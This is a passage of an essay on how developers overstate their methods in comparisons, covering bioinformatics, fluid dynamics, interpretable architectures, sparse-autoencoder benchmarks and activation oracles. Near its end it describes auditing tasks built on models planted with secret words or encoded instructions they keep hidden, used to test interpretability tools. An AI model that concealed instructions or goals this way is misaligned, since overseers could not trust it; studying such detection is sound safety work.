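The formula assumes that the developer picks exactly the best results. A developer who chooses partly for other reasons, such as how easy a case is to explain, will inflate the lead less. If the appeal of a case correlates at 0.5 with A's lead on it, the expected 10 points fall to 5.

A developer who chooses tasks before running either tool will also usually gain less, because nobody can predict the noise. Suppose the developer considers twelve tasks, guesses which four suit A best, and runs only those. If noise is half the variance and the guesses have a correlation of 0.7 with the real differences, the expected lead is about 5 points, and it would be the same in a re-run.

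Assuming that the differences are independent tends to overstate what a developer can gain by picking among the tasks tried. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related versions of a model may offer only as much room for selection as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how closely their scores move together. Likewise, if the differences on any two of the twelve tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the best four exceed the average by about 7 points, down from 10. But when tasks are similar, all twelve might happen to suit A, and then even publishing every result would give A a misleading lead.

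Assuming a normal distribution can make the estimated inflation too high or too low. Some pairs of tools may score about the same on most tasks and very differently on a few, a pattern better described by a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal. With σ = 10, the single best of 100 tasks would show a lead of about 32 points under the Laplace distribution and 25 under the normal. For the best third of a long list, the average lead would be about 10 points under the Laplace and 11 under the normal. The normal distribution is a poor description when each task counts only as solved or unsolved. If A alone solves four of twelve tasks, B alone solves another four and both solve the rest, each developer can pick the four tasks that only their own tool solves and report four successes against none for the rival.

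Finally, the formula underestimates the inflation because it leaves out tuning. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* says that researchers often optimise a new algorithm to the datasets they use while developing it, and that this is probably the most subtle source of over-optimism. Tuning makes a tool better on those particular tasks, so its effect remains when the same tasks are re-run. If tuning adds 3 points to A's lead on each of the twelve tasks and nothing elsewhere, the published lead rises from 10 points to 13. The lead would then be 8 points in a re-run on the same four tasks and still zero on new tasks.

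## Has the bias been measured where computational methods are compared?

In bioinformatics, statistics and machine learning, developers usually introduce a method by comparing it with older ones, and other researchers often repeat the comparison later. Researchers can therefore measure how much developers overstate their methods' advantage.

Anne-Laure Boulesteix and Manuel Eugster described the problem in their 2012 paper *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*. They wrote that hundreds of authors had claimed over twelve years that their new method of classifying samples by gene activity beat the existing ones, which suggested that something was wrong with the comparisons. They asked readers to imagine medical journals that published only small, early trials of new treatments and never the large trials that should follow.

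They call a comparison neutral if it meets three conditions. The comparison must be the main purpose of the paper. The authors must be reasonably impartial; someone who published a method six months ago is less impartial than a consultant who has used several of the methods and studied three of them closely. The authors must also choose the methods, measures and data sets on rational grounds, ideally by sampling data sets from the field of interest.

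Boulesteix and Eugster blame the bias on how developers treat rival methods, as well as on the choice of data sets and tuning. A developer tends to accept a rival's results when a programming error makes them slightly worse, but would search stubbornly for an error that hurt their own method. Developers may also run rival methods with poor settings or leave out the strongest ones.

Selective publication adds to the problem. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams that have the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a lucky result, and one adjusts the method until it appears to win. Readers then find two papers in favour of the idea and none against it.

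Neutral comparisons also have weaknesses. They often include only 10 to 15 data sets, which Boulesteix and Eugster think is probably too few. They also apply every method in a standardised way, which ignores the judgement of a skilled analyst. That would be a serious omission for interpretability tools, whose results depend heavily on who uses them.

### The same pairs of methods in later papers

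Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) measured the drop directly in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*. They studied methods for cleaning up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks called methylation at about 450,000 places on human DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that were compared first by the newer method's developers, when they introduced it, and later by authors with no stake in either method. Some of these later authors were running a dedicated benchmark, and others were introducing a third method.

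| Who compared the two methods | Newer method ranked higher, counting whole papers | Newer method ranked higher, counting each part of a paper separately |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the newer method | 18 of 19 (95%) | 136.5 of 164 (83%) |
| Authors who had developed neither | 49.5 of 77 (64%) | 408.5 of 667 (61%) |

Ties count as half a win. At the later rate of 64%, the developers would have reported about 12 wins in 19 comparisons instead of 18 wins. General progress can't explain the gap, because both rows of the whole-paper count use the same pairs. But progress probably explains why the newer methods still won more than half of the later comparisons.

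Part of the gap may not come from the developers' bias. Boulesteix and Eugster warn that authors who introduce a third method tend to give its rivals little attention, and careless runs add noise that pulls any win rate towards 50%. The person who extracted the rankings also knew which papers came from developers, expected them to be more favourable, and had to interpret some ambiguous graphs. Buchka and colleagues didn't search the literature systematically, and they counted wins without measuring their size. The result is good evidence that the bias exists in this field, but only a rough guide to how large it is.

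### Swapping the study designs

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) investigated why methods do worse in later papers. They took two methods built for the same job and tested each one using the data sets, competing methods and measures of success that the other's developers had chosen. They did this for two jobs, with two methods for each, and picked methods whose developers had published working code for their results. They first re-ran each original study and confirmed that the method did well in it.

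PINSPlus and NEMO sort cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data. A common test of such methods is whether survival times differ between the subtypes. SFMEB and MBCdeg are methods for finding genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. Their developers tested them mainly on simulated data, where the right answer is known.

| Method | In its own developers' design | In the other team's design |
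|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Best of 4 methods, with significant survival differences on 25 of 34 data sets | Among the worst 3 of 8 methods on the number of data sets with survival differences |
| NEMO | Survival differences on more of the 10 data sets than any rival | Best of 4 methods, with survival differences on 16 of 34 data sets |
| SFMEB | Best in 13 of 15 simulated settings | Worst in 17 of 24 settings |
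| MBCdeg | Good in most settings, but fails in some where more than half of the genes differ | Worst in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did clearly worse in the other team's design. Each of the two cancer methods, PINSPlus and NEMO, found survival differences on more data sets than the other when tested in its own developers' design. A reader of both original papers would have had no warning of this reversal, because neither team had compared the two methods.

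When Nießl and colleagues swapped parts of the designs one at a time, the data sets made the most difference. This surprised them in the cancer study, since both teams had taken the same kinds of data from the same public archive. The ten cancer types in NEMO's design were all among the 34 in PINSPlus's, and PINSPlus had found significant survival differences in nine of the ten on its own developers' versions of the data. For one type of lung cancer, the PINSPlus developers' version had 110 patients with about 23,000 methylation measurements each, while the version in NEMO's design had 341 patients with 5,000 each. The researchers attribute PINSPlus's drop in performance on these cancers mainly to how each team prepared the data. Two papers can therefore name the same data set and still test their methods on quite different data.

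Nießl and colleagues don't assume that any of the developers rigged a design, and all four designs seemed well thought out to them. They consider that developers may fit the design to the method or the method to the design, but they also give more innocent explanations. Nießl and colleagues were not expert users of the methods. Before seeing any results, they decided to keep the developers' published settings. This was fair, but the settings may not have suited the new data. The developers of PINSPlus, for example, might have rescaled NEMO's data.

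A comparison can also leave out the conditions that a method handles well. SFMEB doesn't require users to normalise their data, a step that can go wrong when the data are uneven. SFMEB's developers had included simulations with uneven data, but MBCdeg's developers had not. A user whose data resemble those simulations would be right to prefer SFMEB, even though it came last in most of the other simulations.

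One error in the original SFMEB study had hurt its developers' case. A default software option had inverted some scores, all of them for rival methods. When Nießl and colleagues corrected those scores, SFMEB's lead grew.

NEMO was the only method that held up, and the only one whose developers had not designed a new comparison to test it. They added its results to a benchmark of existing methods that they had published the year before, so they couldn't choose cancers or rival methods to suit NEMO after seeing how it performed. Their original claim was also fairly modest, since two rivals equalled NEMO on one measure and a third beat it on another.

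This is what one would expect if freedom over the design causes much of the over-optimism. But NEMO's own developers built the earlier benchmark. They knew its data well and could have tailored NEMO to it, so borrowing the benchmark's design removed only some of their freedom. NEMO may also simply be a more robust method. Nießl and colleagues examined only four methods, with one new design for each, so they don't claim that their results apply to new methods in general.

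### One benchmark and 288 rankings

Even researchers with no method to promote must make choices that affect the ranking. The year before the swap, Nießl and colleagues took a published neutral benchmark of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive and varied four of its choices. They used either all 18 data sets or one of eight subgroups, such as those with many patients. They tried two measures of accuracy, four ways of filling in results when a method crashed, and four ways of combining scores across data sets. These options gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 defensible rankings.

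Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four more came second. The remaining method, a reference that ignores everything known about the individual patient, still reached third place. Ten of the 13 came last or joint last in at least one ranking.

An honest researcher wouldn't try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated someone who changes one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps a favourite method. They started with the choices readers are least likely to notice, which were how to handle crashes and how to combine scores. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations, and another three came within one place of it. Most needed no more than two changes.

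The rankings weren't arbitrary, though. One method, which used only ordinary clinical information, came first or second in about half of them. The rankings depended most on the choice of measure and data sets, and varied much less once these were fixed. A developer who commits to both in advance gives up most of the freedom to pick a favorable ranking, even if the smaller decisions remain open.

### Sixty-eight winners among sixty-nine studies

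SMOTE is a 2002 technique for data in which one class is rare, such as fraudulent payments among ordinary ones. A classifier trained on such data can score well while ignoring the rare class. SMOTE adds artificial examples of the rare class, each at a random point on the line between a real example and one of its nearest neighbours in that class. Developers have since proposed many variants and rival techniques.

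*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies that propose a method for such data. In 68 of them, the developers report that their own method is the best overall, although 41 of these mention an exception. Steady progress is an unlikely explanation for the claims that predate a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, who had no stake in the ranking and ran 85 such methods on 104 data sets. If each method had beaten the ones before it, the gains should have accumulated, but the best method for each type of classifier beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The benchmark doesn't cover variants published after it.

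The developers' own tables are less one-sided than their conclusions. In 29 papers that report results for both the new method and SMOTE on each data set, the new method does better in 79% of the 1,395 comparisons, excluding ties, and most of the papers show at least one loss. Buchka and colleagues found the same difference between the developers' overall rankings and the separate parts of their papers, so readers can learn more from the detailed results than from the abstract.

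Intharah and colleagues also found that researchers in 35 of 71 studies, including two that proposed no method, picked the reported settings by looking at results on their evaluation data. One team chose the best of 294 configurations of its own method but tried only two for SMOTE.

Developers won 75% of the time on data they had modified or generated themselves, slightly less than the 80% on original data. Intharah and colleagues had suspected the opposite, but freedom to alter the data doesn't seem to be what inflated these results.

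The choice of measure can make the whole approach look more useful than it is. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with doing nothing on 636 combinations of data set and classifier. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of them on the G-mean, the most popular measure in the studies they reviewed, but in only 49.7% on a measure of how well the classifier separates the two classes. They explain that SMOTE mainly makes a classifier more likely to predict the rare class, which raises the G-mean. A user can get the same effect more easily by lowering the score at which the classifier predicts the rare class.

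The only team that didn't declare its own method the winner was also the only one that had registered its study in advance. Yadav and Vijay (2025) found their new method no better than doing nothing, duplicating rare examples at random, or class weighting, which makes errors on the rare class count for more during training. A single study can't show that registration led them to report this result. Theirs was also the only study in the review to include plain class weighting among the competitors, so the comparison may have been harder to win. Researchers who are willing to register a study may also be more willing to publish a disappointing result, and the method itself may have been weaker than most. Separating these explanations would require many registered and unregistered studies that test similar methods against equally strong competitors.

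The review is also limited because it covers a selection of influential papers rather than a random sample, and because AI agents did much of the coding. Other agents repeated samples of the coding blind, and the review team checked some of the results. Coding errors could shift some of the percentages, but they are unlikely to turn 68 out of 69 into an even split.

### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

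McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied a field where accuracy is comparatively easy to check. Engineers use numerical solvers to calculate how fluids move, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. Of the 82 papers that compare the speed of the two methods, researchers claim that machine learning is faster in 76 and slower in four.

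McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 winning papers (79%) used a weak baseline. In some, the developers trained a network on the output of a very accurate solver and then compared the network's speed with that of the same solver. But the network's answers were less accurate, and a solver can also run much faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. A fair comparison requires equal accuracy or equal running time, as well as an efficient solver, and many developers had picked a slow one.

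The two researchers then repeated ten of the studies with stronger baselines, and the standard solver beat the neural network in seven. The researchers had mostly picked well-known papers on simpler problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. They relied on their own expertise to decide which baselines were weak, but gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Papers with strong baselines tended to claim smaller gains.

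A weak baseline is harder to expose than a favourable choice of tasks. In the earlier notation, it lowers b(t) on every task, which inflates the apparent uplift s(t) − b(t). An independent tester who drew new tasks at random but kept the developer's baseline would still overestimate the uplift.

### What carries over to interpretability

Over-optimism appears in research on subjects as different as genes and fluids. Developers of interpretability tools have the same freedoms and incentives that cause it there, so it would be surprising if they were immune.

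The methods of measuring this bias are harder to transfer to interpretability. Nießl and colleagues could swap designs because both cancer methods accept the same kind of data and return the same kind of answer. An attribution graph and an activation oracle produce quite different outputs, and most current tools need a component trained for the particular model under study. Someone who wanted to test a tool on another team's tasks might first have to train that component, and a poor result could then be due to the training. Interpretability also has fewer shared data sets, so there are few pairs of tools that several teams have compared on the same tasks. A count like that of Buchka and colleagues requires such pairs.

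Researchers who study language models also often lack a known right answer. McGreivy and Hakim could overturn a claim by running a better solver to the same accuracy. If two tools give different explanations of why a chatbot refused a request, there may be no comparable way to tell which is right. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* notes that the truth is often unknown in real biological data too, and recommends simulations, in which researchers build in the answer. But SFMEB and MBCdeg each did well on their own developers' simulations and badly on the other team's. A known answer makes the scoring objective, but developers can still build the kind of problem their method solves best.

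Developers have more freedom to favour their own tool when people judge the results than when a score is computed. The closest parallel may be gene set analysis, in which biologists use software to work out what a long list of genes has in common. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* reviewed 153 papers on such tools and found that only 61 included any validation. The most common kind was to argue, usually from a search of the literature, that the tool's results fitted existing biological knowledge better than its rivals' did. Two of the rarest kinds were experimental confirmation and partly blind tests, in which one person collects the samples and another uses the tool to guess where they came from. Developers of interpretability tools have much the same freedom when they judge an explanation by whether it sounds plausible. They could at least have someone else grade the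 explanations without knowing which tool produced them.

None of the percentages from these fields should serve as a correction factor for interpretability. They mostly concern claims that a new method beats an older one, and many interpretability case studies don't compare the tool with any other method.

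## How are comparisons between interpretable architectures affected?

Some researchers try to build networks that are easier to understand, rather than better tools for interpreting ordinary ones. They change how they train a network, or they change its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts and the arithmetic each part performs. They then have to show that the new network is easier to understand than an ordinary one that performs about as well.

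Developers have even more control over a comparison between architectures than over a test of a tool. The developer of a tool usually applies it to a model that somebody trained for another purpose. The developers of an architecture train both the new network and the ordinary one, so they also choose the training data, the size of each network and how much effort to put into tuning it. They choose the tasks, and they often invent the measure of how understandable a network is, since the field has not agreed on one. They also choose the method for interpreting the two networks, and a method that suits the new one may make the ordinary one seem harder to understand than it is.

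The claim is also comparative, so a single success can't support it. Outsiders can rarely check it easily, because they usually have to train new networks to try the architecture on their own problems.

### Rating neurons without knowing the model

Many neurons in an ordinary language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce this mixing at Anthropic by changing the formula that sets how strongly each neuron responds:

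SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with larger numbers getting larger shares. Multiplying each neuron's response by its share preserves a strong response in a single neuron and shrinks one that is spread over many. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays about the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size.

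"Softmax Linear Units" compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (50 billion parameters), using 60 neurons from each model. For each neuron, an evaluator spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated it. The evaluator marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest responses. The evaluators were three of the paper's authors, but they saw the neurons in random order and didn't know which model each came from.

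In models of up to 40 layers, evaluators marked about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the margin of error on that nine-point gap is about plus or minus 17 points, so the 64-layer comparison alone doesn't show that SoLU helped.

Blinding prevented evaluators from knowingly giving their own architecture the benefit of the doubt, and random sampling prevented them from picking its best neurons. They still applied different standards. One evaluator marked only about 20% of the ordinary neurons as interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two, apparently because this evaluator was less willing to ignore weak responses. All three marked about 60% for SoLU, so they all found an advantage for it but disagreed about its size. Despite the blinding, they may also sometimes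 have been able to guess the model, because SoLU suppresses weak responses and they saw the strength of each response as a shade of red.

The larger problem was that evaluators saw only the text that activated a neuron most strongly, and SoLU is designed to clean up strong responses. Elhage and colleagues suspected that other features were still present as weak responses, which LayerNorm then scaled back up. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". He found many more unrelated examples after the LayerNorm step than before it, especially where the neuron was only slightly active. This check was informal and unblinded, but it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to see by hiding others.

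The researchers later added a note to the paper saying that the measure is "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments". Blinding couldn't have exposed this problem, because an impartial evaluator would have used the same measure.

Other parts of the study worked against the developers' interest. They rated neurons from a model with LayerNorm but without SoLU, and it scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so some of the gain may have come from LayerNorm, which they had added only to restore performance. They also used settings from earlier work for the ordinary models and didn't tune SoLU, which makes its equal performance more convincing.

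### Twenty tasks written by the developers

A network's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks at OpenAI with most of these weights forced to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, which leaves far fewer connections for a researcher to trace.

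They wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each, the network has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Another is to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, the part of the network that can do the task alone. They froze as many units as possible at their average values while keeping the error below a fixed limit, and counted the connections that remained. Averaged across the tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse network than in an ordinary one that predicted code about equally well.

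This is much better evidence than a few hand-picked examples. The paper lists every task the team wrote, so readers know how many there were. The researchers tuned the search separately for each combination of network and task, which makes it less likely that the ordinary network lost because of poor settings. They also rejected a test that missed parts of the computation, even though it made good scores easier to get. A 16-fold gap is too large to result from a lucky choice of 20 tasks, unless the ratio varies enormously from task to task.

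But the tasks are all simple and closely related, so the ratio may be quite different for harder ones. The developers also shaped the training data, hoping to make circuits easier to observe in small networks. Of its 35 billion tokens, 10 billion were Python code generated to be especially simple and repetitive.

The result also depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could replace every unit in a circuit with a simple two-value switch, which would make the circuit easier to explain. Sparser weights produced smaller circuits but generally made this replacement less successful, although the results were noisy. A team that had chosen replacement success as its main measure might have concluded that networks should be less sparse.

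The comparison also depends on how researchers trace circuits in the ordinary network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary neurons can describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, contrary to a common assumption in the field. A researcher trying to make the ordinary network look good might therefore find smaller circuits in it. The two networks in the 16-fold comparison also needed very different amounts of computation, since a weight-sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one of similar ability.

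The researchers fully worked out the circuits for only three tasks. They chose tasks that seemed simple and spent about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 units and 9 connections. The one for nested brackets averages a signal over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the network to close the brackets wrongly. The network did make this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success strongly supports the explanation.

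Even among these three, the difficulty rose quickly. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and components the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers acknowledge that circuit size captures only part of what makes a network understandable, and that they don't know how the method would scale to complex behaviour. Readers who see only the 16-fold figure can easily miss these limits.

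*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the comparison beyond Python. It covers the OpenAI network, a weight-sparse and an ordinary network trained on simple stories, and an ordinary pretrained model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time in the weight-sparse networks, but not in the ordinary ones. This makes it less likely that the advantage is limited to the 20 tasks. However, simple stories are also easy material, and the study uses its own definition of an interpretable weight.

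### Scores that change when the architecture doesn't

Developers have proposed many variants of the sparse autoencoder, which differ, for example, in how they limit the number of active features. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so developers often compare variants with automatic scores. One language model describes each feature, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active.

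van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied how much these scores depend on the scoring procedure. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score. They varied the collection of text, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation than the autoencoder's architecture did, on every score and for both models. In one case, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the architecture for less than 7%.

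They also calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and a value near 0 means the scores from one run are almost no help in predicting which features will score well in the next. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor. Each cell below gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

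| What changed between runs | Simulation: how active is the feature on each word? | Detection: which passages activate it? | Fuzzing: are the marked words the right ones? | Purity: do only examples of the concept activate it strongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
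| Model that writes descriptions | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of descriptions | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Some of the low values for different collections of text may be legitimate, because a feature can have a clear meaning in computer code but rarely appear in Wikipedia. This explanation does not apply to the random sample.

van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that developers can run before they compare architectures. The developer repeats the scoring several times and changes one thing, by default the random sample. The score passes if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the top-ranked features overlap between runs at least twice as much as they would by chance. None of the four scores in the table would pass the first part with a new random sample. They also ask developers to report the text, how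 they selected examples, the number of random samples, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability.

These figures concern individual features. An average over many features can be much steadier, because random errors in the scores largely cancel out. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same autoencoder five times, with 1,000 randomly chosen features each time, and the average varied by only about 0.5%. A developer's selection of the "most interpretable" features from one run is therefore weak evidence compared with averages measured under identical conditions.

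Comparing averages from different papers is still risky. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, the average simulation score for Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the text, and scoring more features wouldn't remove that difference. However, the small share of variation due to architecture doesn't prove that the scores are insensitive to differences in interpretability, since the three architectures compared may be about equally interpretable. Van der Ben and colleagues also used only one scoring model and one layer of each language model.

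### Benchmarks that pick different winners

Chanin mainly examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, which he had helped build. Two of the tests failed badly. One checks whether removing the features for a profession leaves other professions intact, and at some settings its scores fell as the autoencoder was trained more. The other checks whether removing a few features can correct a biased classifier. On artificial data with known features, it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones.

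A score can also stay steady despite important faults. When Chanin scrambled the part of an autoencoder that rebuilds activations from features, the automatic description score stayed at 0.79.

Developers more often need to compare variants that differ only slightly. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured only how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. On nine of the others, each starting point produced a different winner. A developer who trained each variant once could have published any of three rankings on those nine measures without doing anything unusual.

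Using more data sets probably makes it easier to detect small differences between architectures. One SAEBench test uses 5 data sets, and a newer version uses 113. Between two single runs, the smallest difference that Chanin considers trustworthy was 0.035 on the old version and 0.004 on the new one. The new version also fits its classifiers more carefully, so the number of data sets may not explain the whole improvement.

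An unstable measure gives developers more chances to obtain a favourable result. Suppose four variants are equally good and a developer tests them on six unrelated measures. Each variant has a one in four chance of winning on any given measure, so the developer's own variant has an 82% chance of winning on at least one. Treating the measures as unrelated is fairly realistic for similar variants, since the rankings from the measures Chanin considered informative had an average correlation of only 0.08.

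Repeated runs give developers more chances to get a favorable score. At one setting of the test with the biased classifier, scores for the same autoencoder had a standard deviation of 0.022. If a developer reports the best of five runs for their own variant and a single run for an equally good rival, the expected lead is about 0.026. This can happen innocently if the developer repeats only the disappointing runs. Noise can also hide small but real improvements.

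Repeating the test shrinks a lead that comes from lucky runs, but not one that comes from suitable data or settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on artificial data in which one variant recovered all the true features when its assumptions about how often features occur were right, but only 3.9% when they were wrong. A rival recovered 98.4% when it could use 20 features at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. A developer could make either method come out ahead by choosing the data and the rival's setting.

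### Running every architecture on every task set

A fairer test would run every architecture, including the ordinary one, on every developer's tasks and on a neutral set chosen by somebody with no architecture to promote. It would report each result separately. The table shows invented results for two new architectures, A and B, as the percentage of tasks on which investigators found the right explanation.

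| Architecture | A's developers' tasks | B's developers' tasks | Neutral tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 52 | 50 |
| B | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 40 | 41 | 42 |

Each new architecture scores highest on its own developers' tasks, which often happens when rivals are equally good. If A's developers published only the first column, readers would see A leading B by 24 points and the ordinary network by 32. On the neutral tasks, A and B score the same, and both lead the ordinary network by 8 points.

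The average of the first two columns is also misleading. Let μ be A's true lead over B, and let h_A and h_B be the advantage that each architecture gets from its own developers' tasks. A's lead is then μ + h_A in the first column and μ − h_B in the second, which averages to:

μ + (h_A − h_B)/2

The two advantages cancel only if they are equal. Here they are 24 and 8 points, so A leads by 8 points on average even though μ is zero. Averaging benefits the team whose tasks favour its own architecture more, so the comparison needs the neutral set.

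The organisers should fix the scoring procedure before anyone sees results and train each architecture from several random starts. If the developers disagree about which measure to use, the organisers can report a separate table for each. The developers of A and B should set up the methods for reading their own networks, and someone who wants the ordinary network to win should do the same for that one. The report should also state how much computation each network uses, because one may need far more than another to perform equally well.

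Some cells in the comparison table may have to stay empty. For example, OpenAI's weight-sparse networks were trained only on Python, so they can't be tested on history or medicine. The organisers should mark such cells as impossible instead of dropping the column, because users need to know which tasks an architecture can't perform.

### Early tests on small tasks

Developers can fairly reply that a new architecture may work only on small tasks at first. Weight-sparse networks are so expensive to train that nobody could build one to compete with a leading chatbot, and judging them on ordinary chatbot questions would rule out the idea before anyone had a chance to improve it. Small tasks also let researchers check an explanation in detail, as the bracket experiment showed. An early comparison on such tasks is legitimate if the developers state, in both the abstract and the discussion of limits,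 who wrote the tasks, how simple they are and how large the networks were.

Gao and colleagues largely do this. In their abstract, they mention the hand-crafted tasks and the difficulty of scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also claim "an unprecedented level of human understandability", which needs the same qualification because they worked out only three circuits by hand.

An early comparison is more useful if it covers several network sizes. Elhage and colleagues tested five, which let them warn readers that SoLU's advantage shrank in the largest model. Gao and colleagues found that larger weight-sparse networks offered a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, which is encouraging, but all their networks were small. Developers who expect an advantage to last can name the network size and kind of task for which it should still hold, so that a later test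 could prove them wrong.

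## What happens when other people test the tool?

Outsiders can often download a finished interpretability tool and test it straight away, whereas testing someone else's architecture usually means training new networks. They can repeat the developers' tasks or use new ones, but they need new tasks to find out whether the developers chose ones that favoured the tool. Activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, are a good example. Outsiders tested them within months, and one of the original developers then helped to revise them.

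### The developers' evidence

Karvonen and colleagues introduced their oracles in December 2025. Each oracle is a copy of the model whose activations it reads, trained further on about a million examples. In roughly 600,000 of these, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and had to predict the words just before or after it. The rest included questions about a model's instructions and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive.

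The developers then tried the oracles on four auditing tasks, all with planted secrets or habits. The Taboo task used 20 models that hint at a secret word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another task, a model followed encoded instructions and kept them secret, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Ordinary prompting did better than the oracle on that task, but the oracle matched or beat every earlier method on the other three.

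Karvonen and colleagues also checked for text inversion, where an oracle answers from reconstructed text. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then collected activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. When they asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the prompt didn't contain the answers, so the oracles must have used more than its text.

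Anthropic, where several of the developers worked, wrote in a summary for a wider audience that trained oracles were "remarkably easy to apply to novel contexts". It also warned that an oracle might draw a conclusion the model itself had not reached, or make up a plausible guess.

### A re-test on new tasks

The developers released their trained oracles, so Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) could test them three months later and publish a post called *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Their project was part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. None of the three had worked on the oracles, but they had some connection to the developers. Karvonen had led the oracle project as a MATS fellow, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda had helped to create the secret-keeping tasks that he and his colleagues borrowed.

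The re-testers wanted more realistic settings than models with planted secrets. They mostly used Qwen3-32B, an ordinary open model that reasons in writing before it answers. It was not one of the four models in the developers' paper, so the re-test changed the model as well as the tasks. A later workshop paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), states the conclusions more carefully. Most of the figures below come from the post, whose summary and main text disagree in places.

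Vagueness was the most common problem. The re-testers probed the oracle 77 times over 33 worked problems in subjects such as geometry and physics, and another language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. For example, the oracle described Qwen as "uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation", which is true of almost anyone checking a sum. The oracle sometimes made up more specific answers. While Qwen worked out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle described it as uncertain about the number of fish in a pond.

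The re-testers then designed three tasks in which text inversion could not help. According to the workshop paper, the oracle performed at or near chance on all three.

In the number task, Qwen had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out any steps, and the oracle had to predict its answer. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, mainly 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The re-testers note that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, but they didn't check. A model that writes a long number digit by digit may not settle on the whole number before it starts, but that doesn't explain why the oracle also failed on 1 + 1, which has a one-digit answer.

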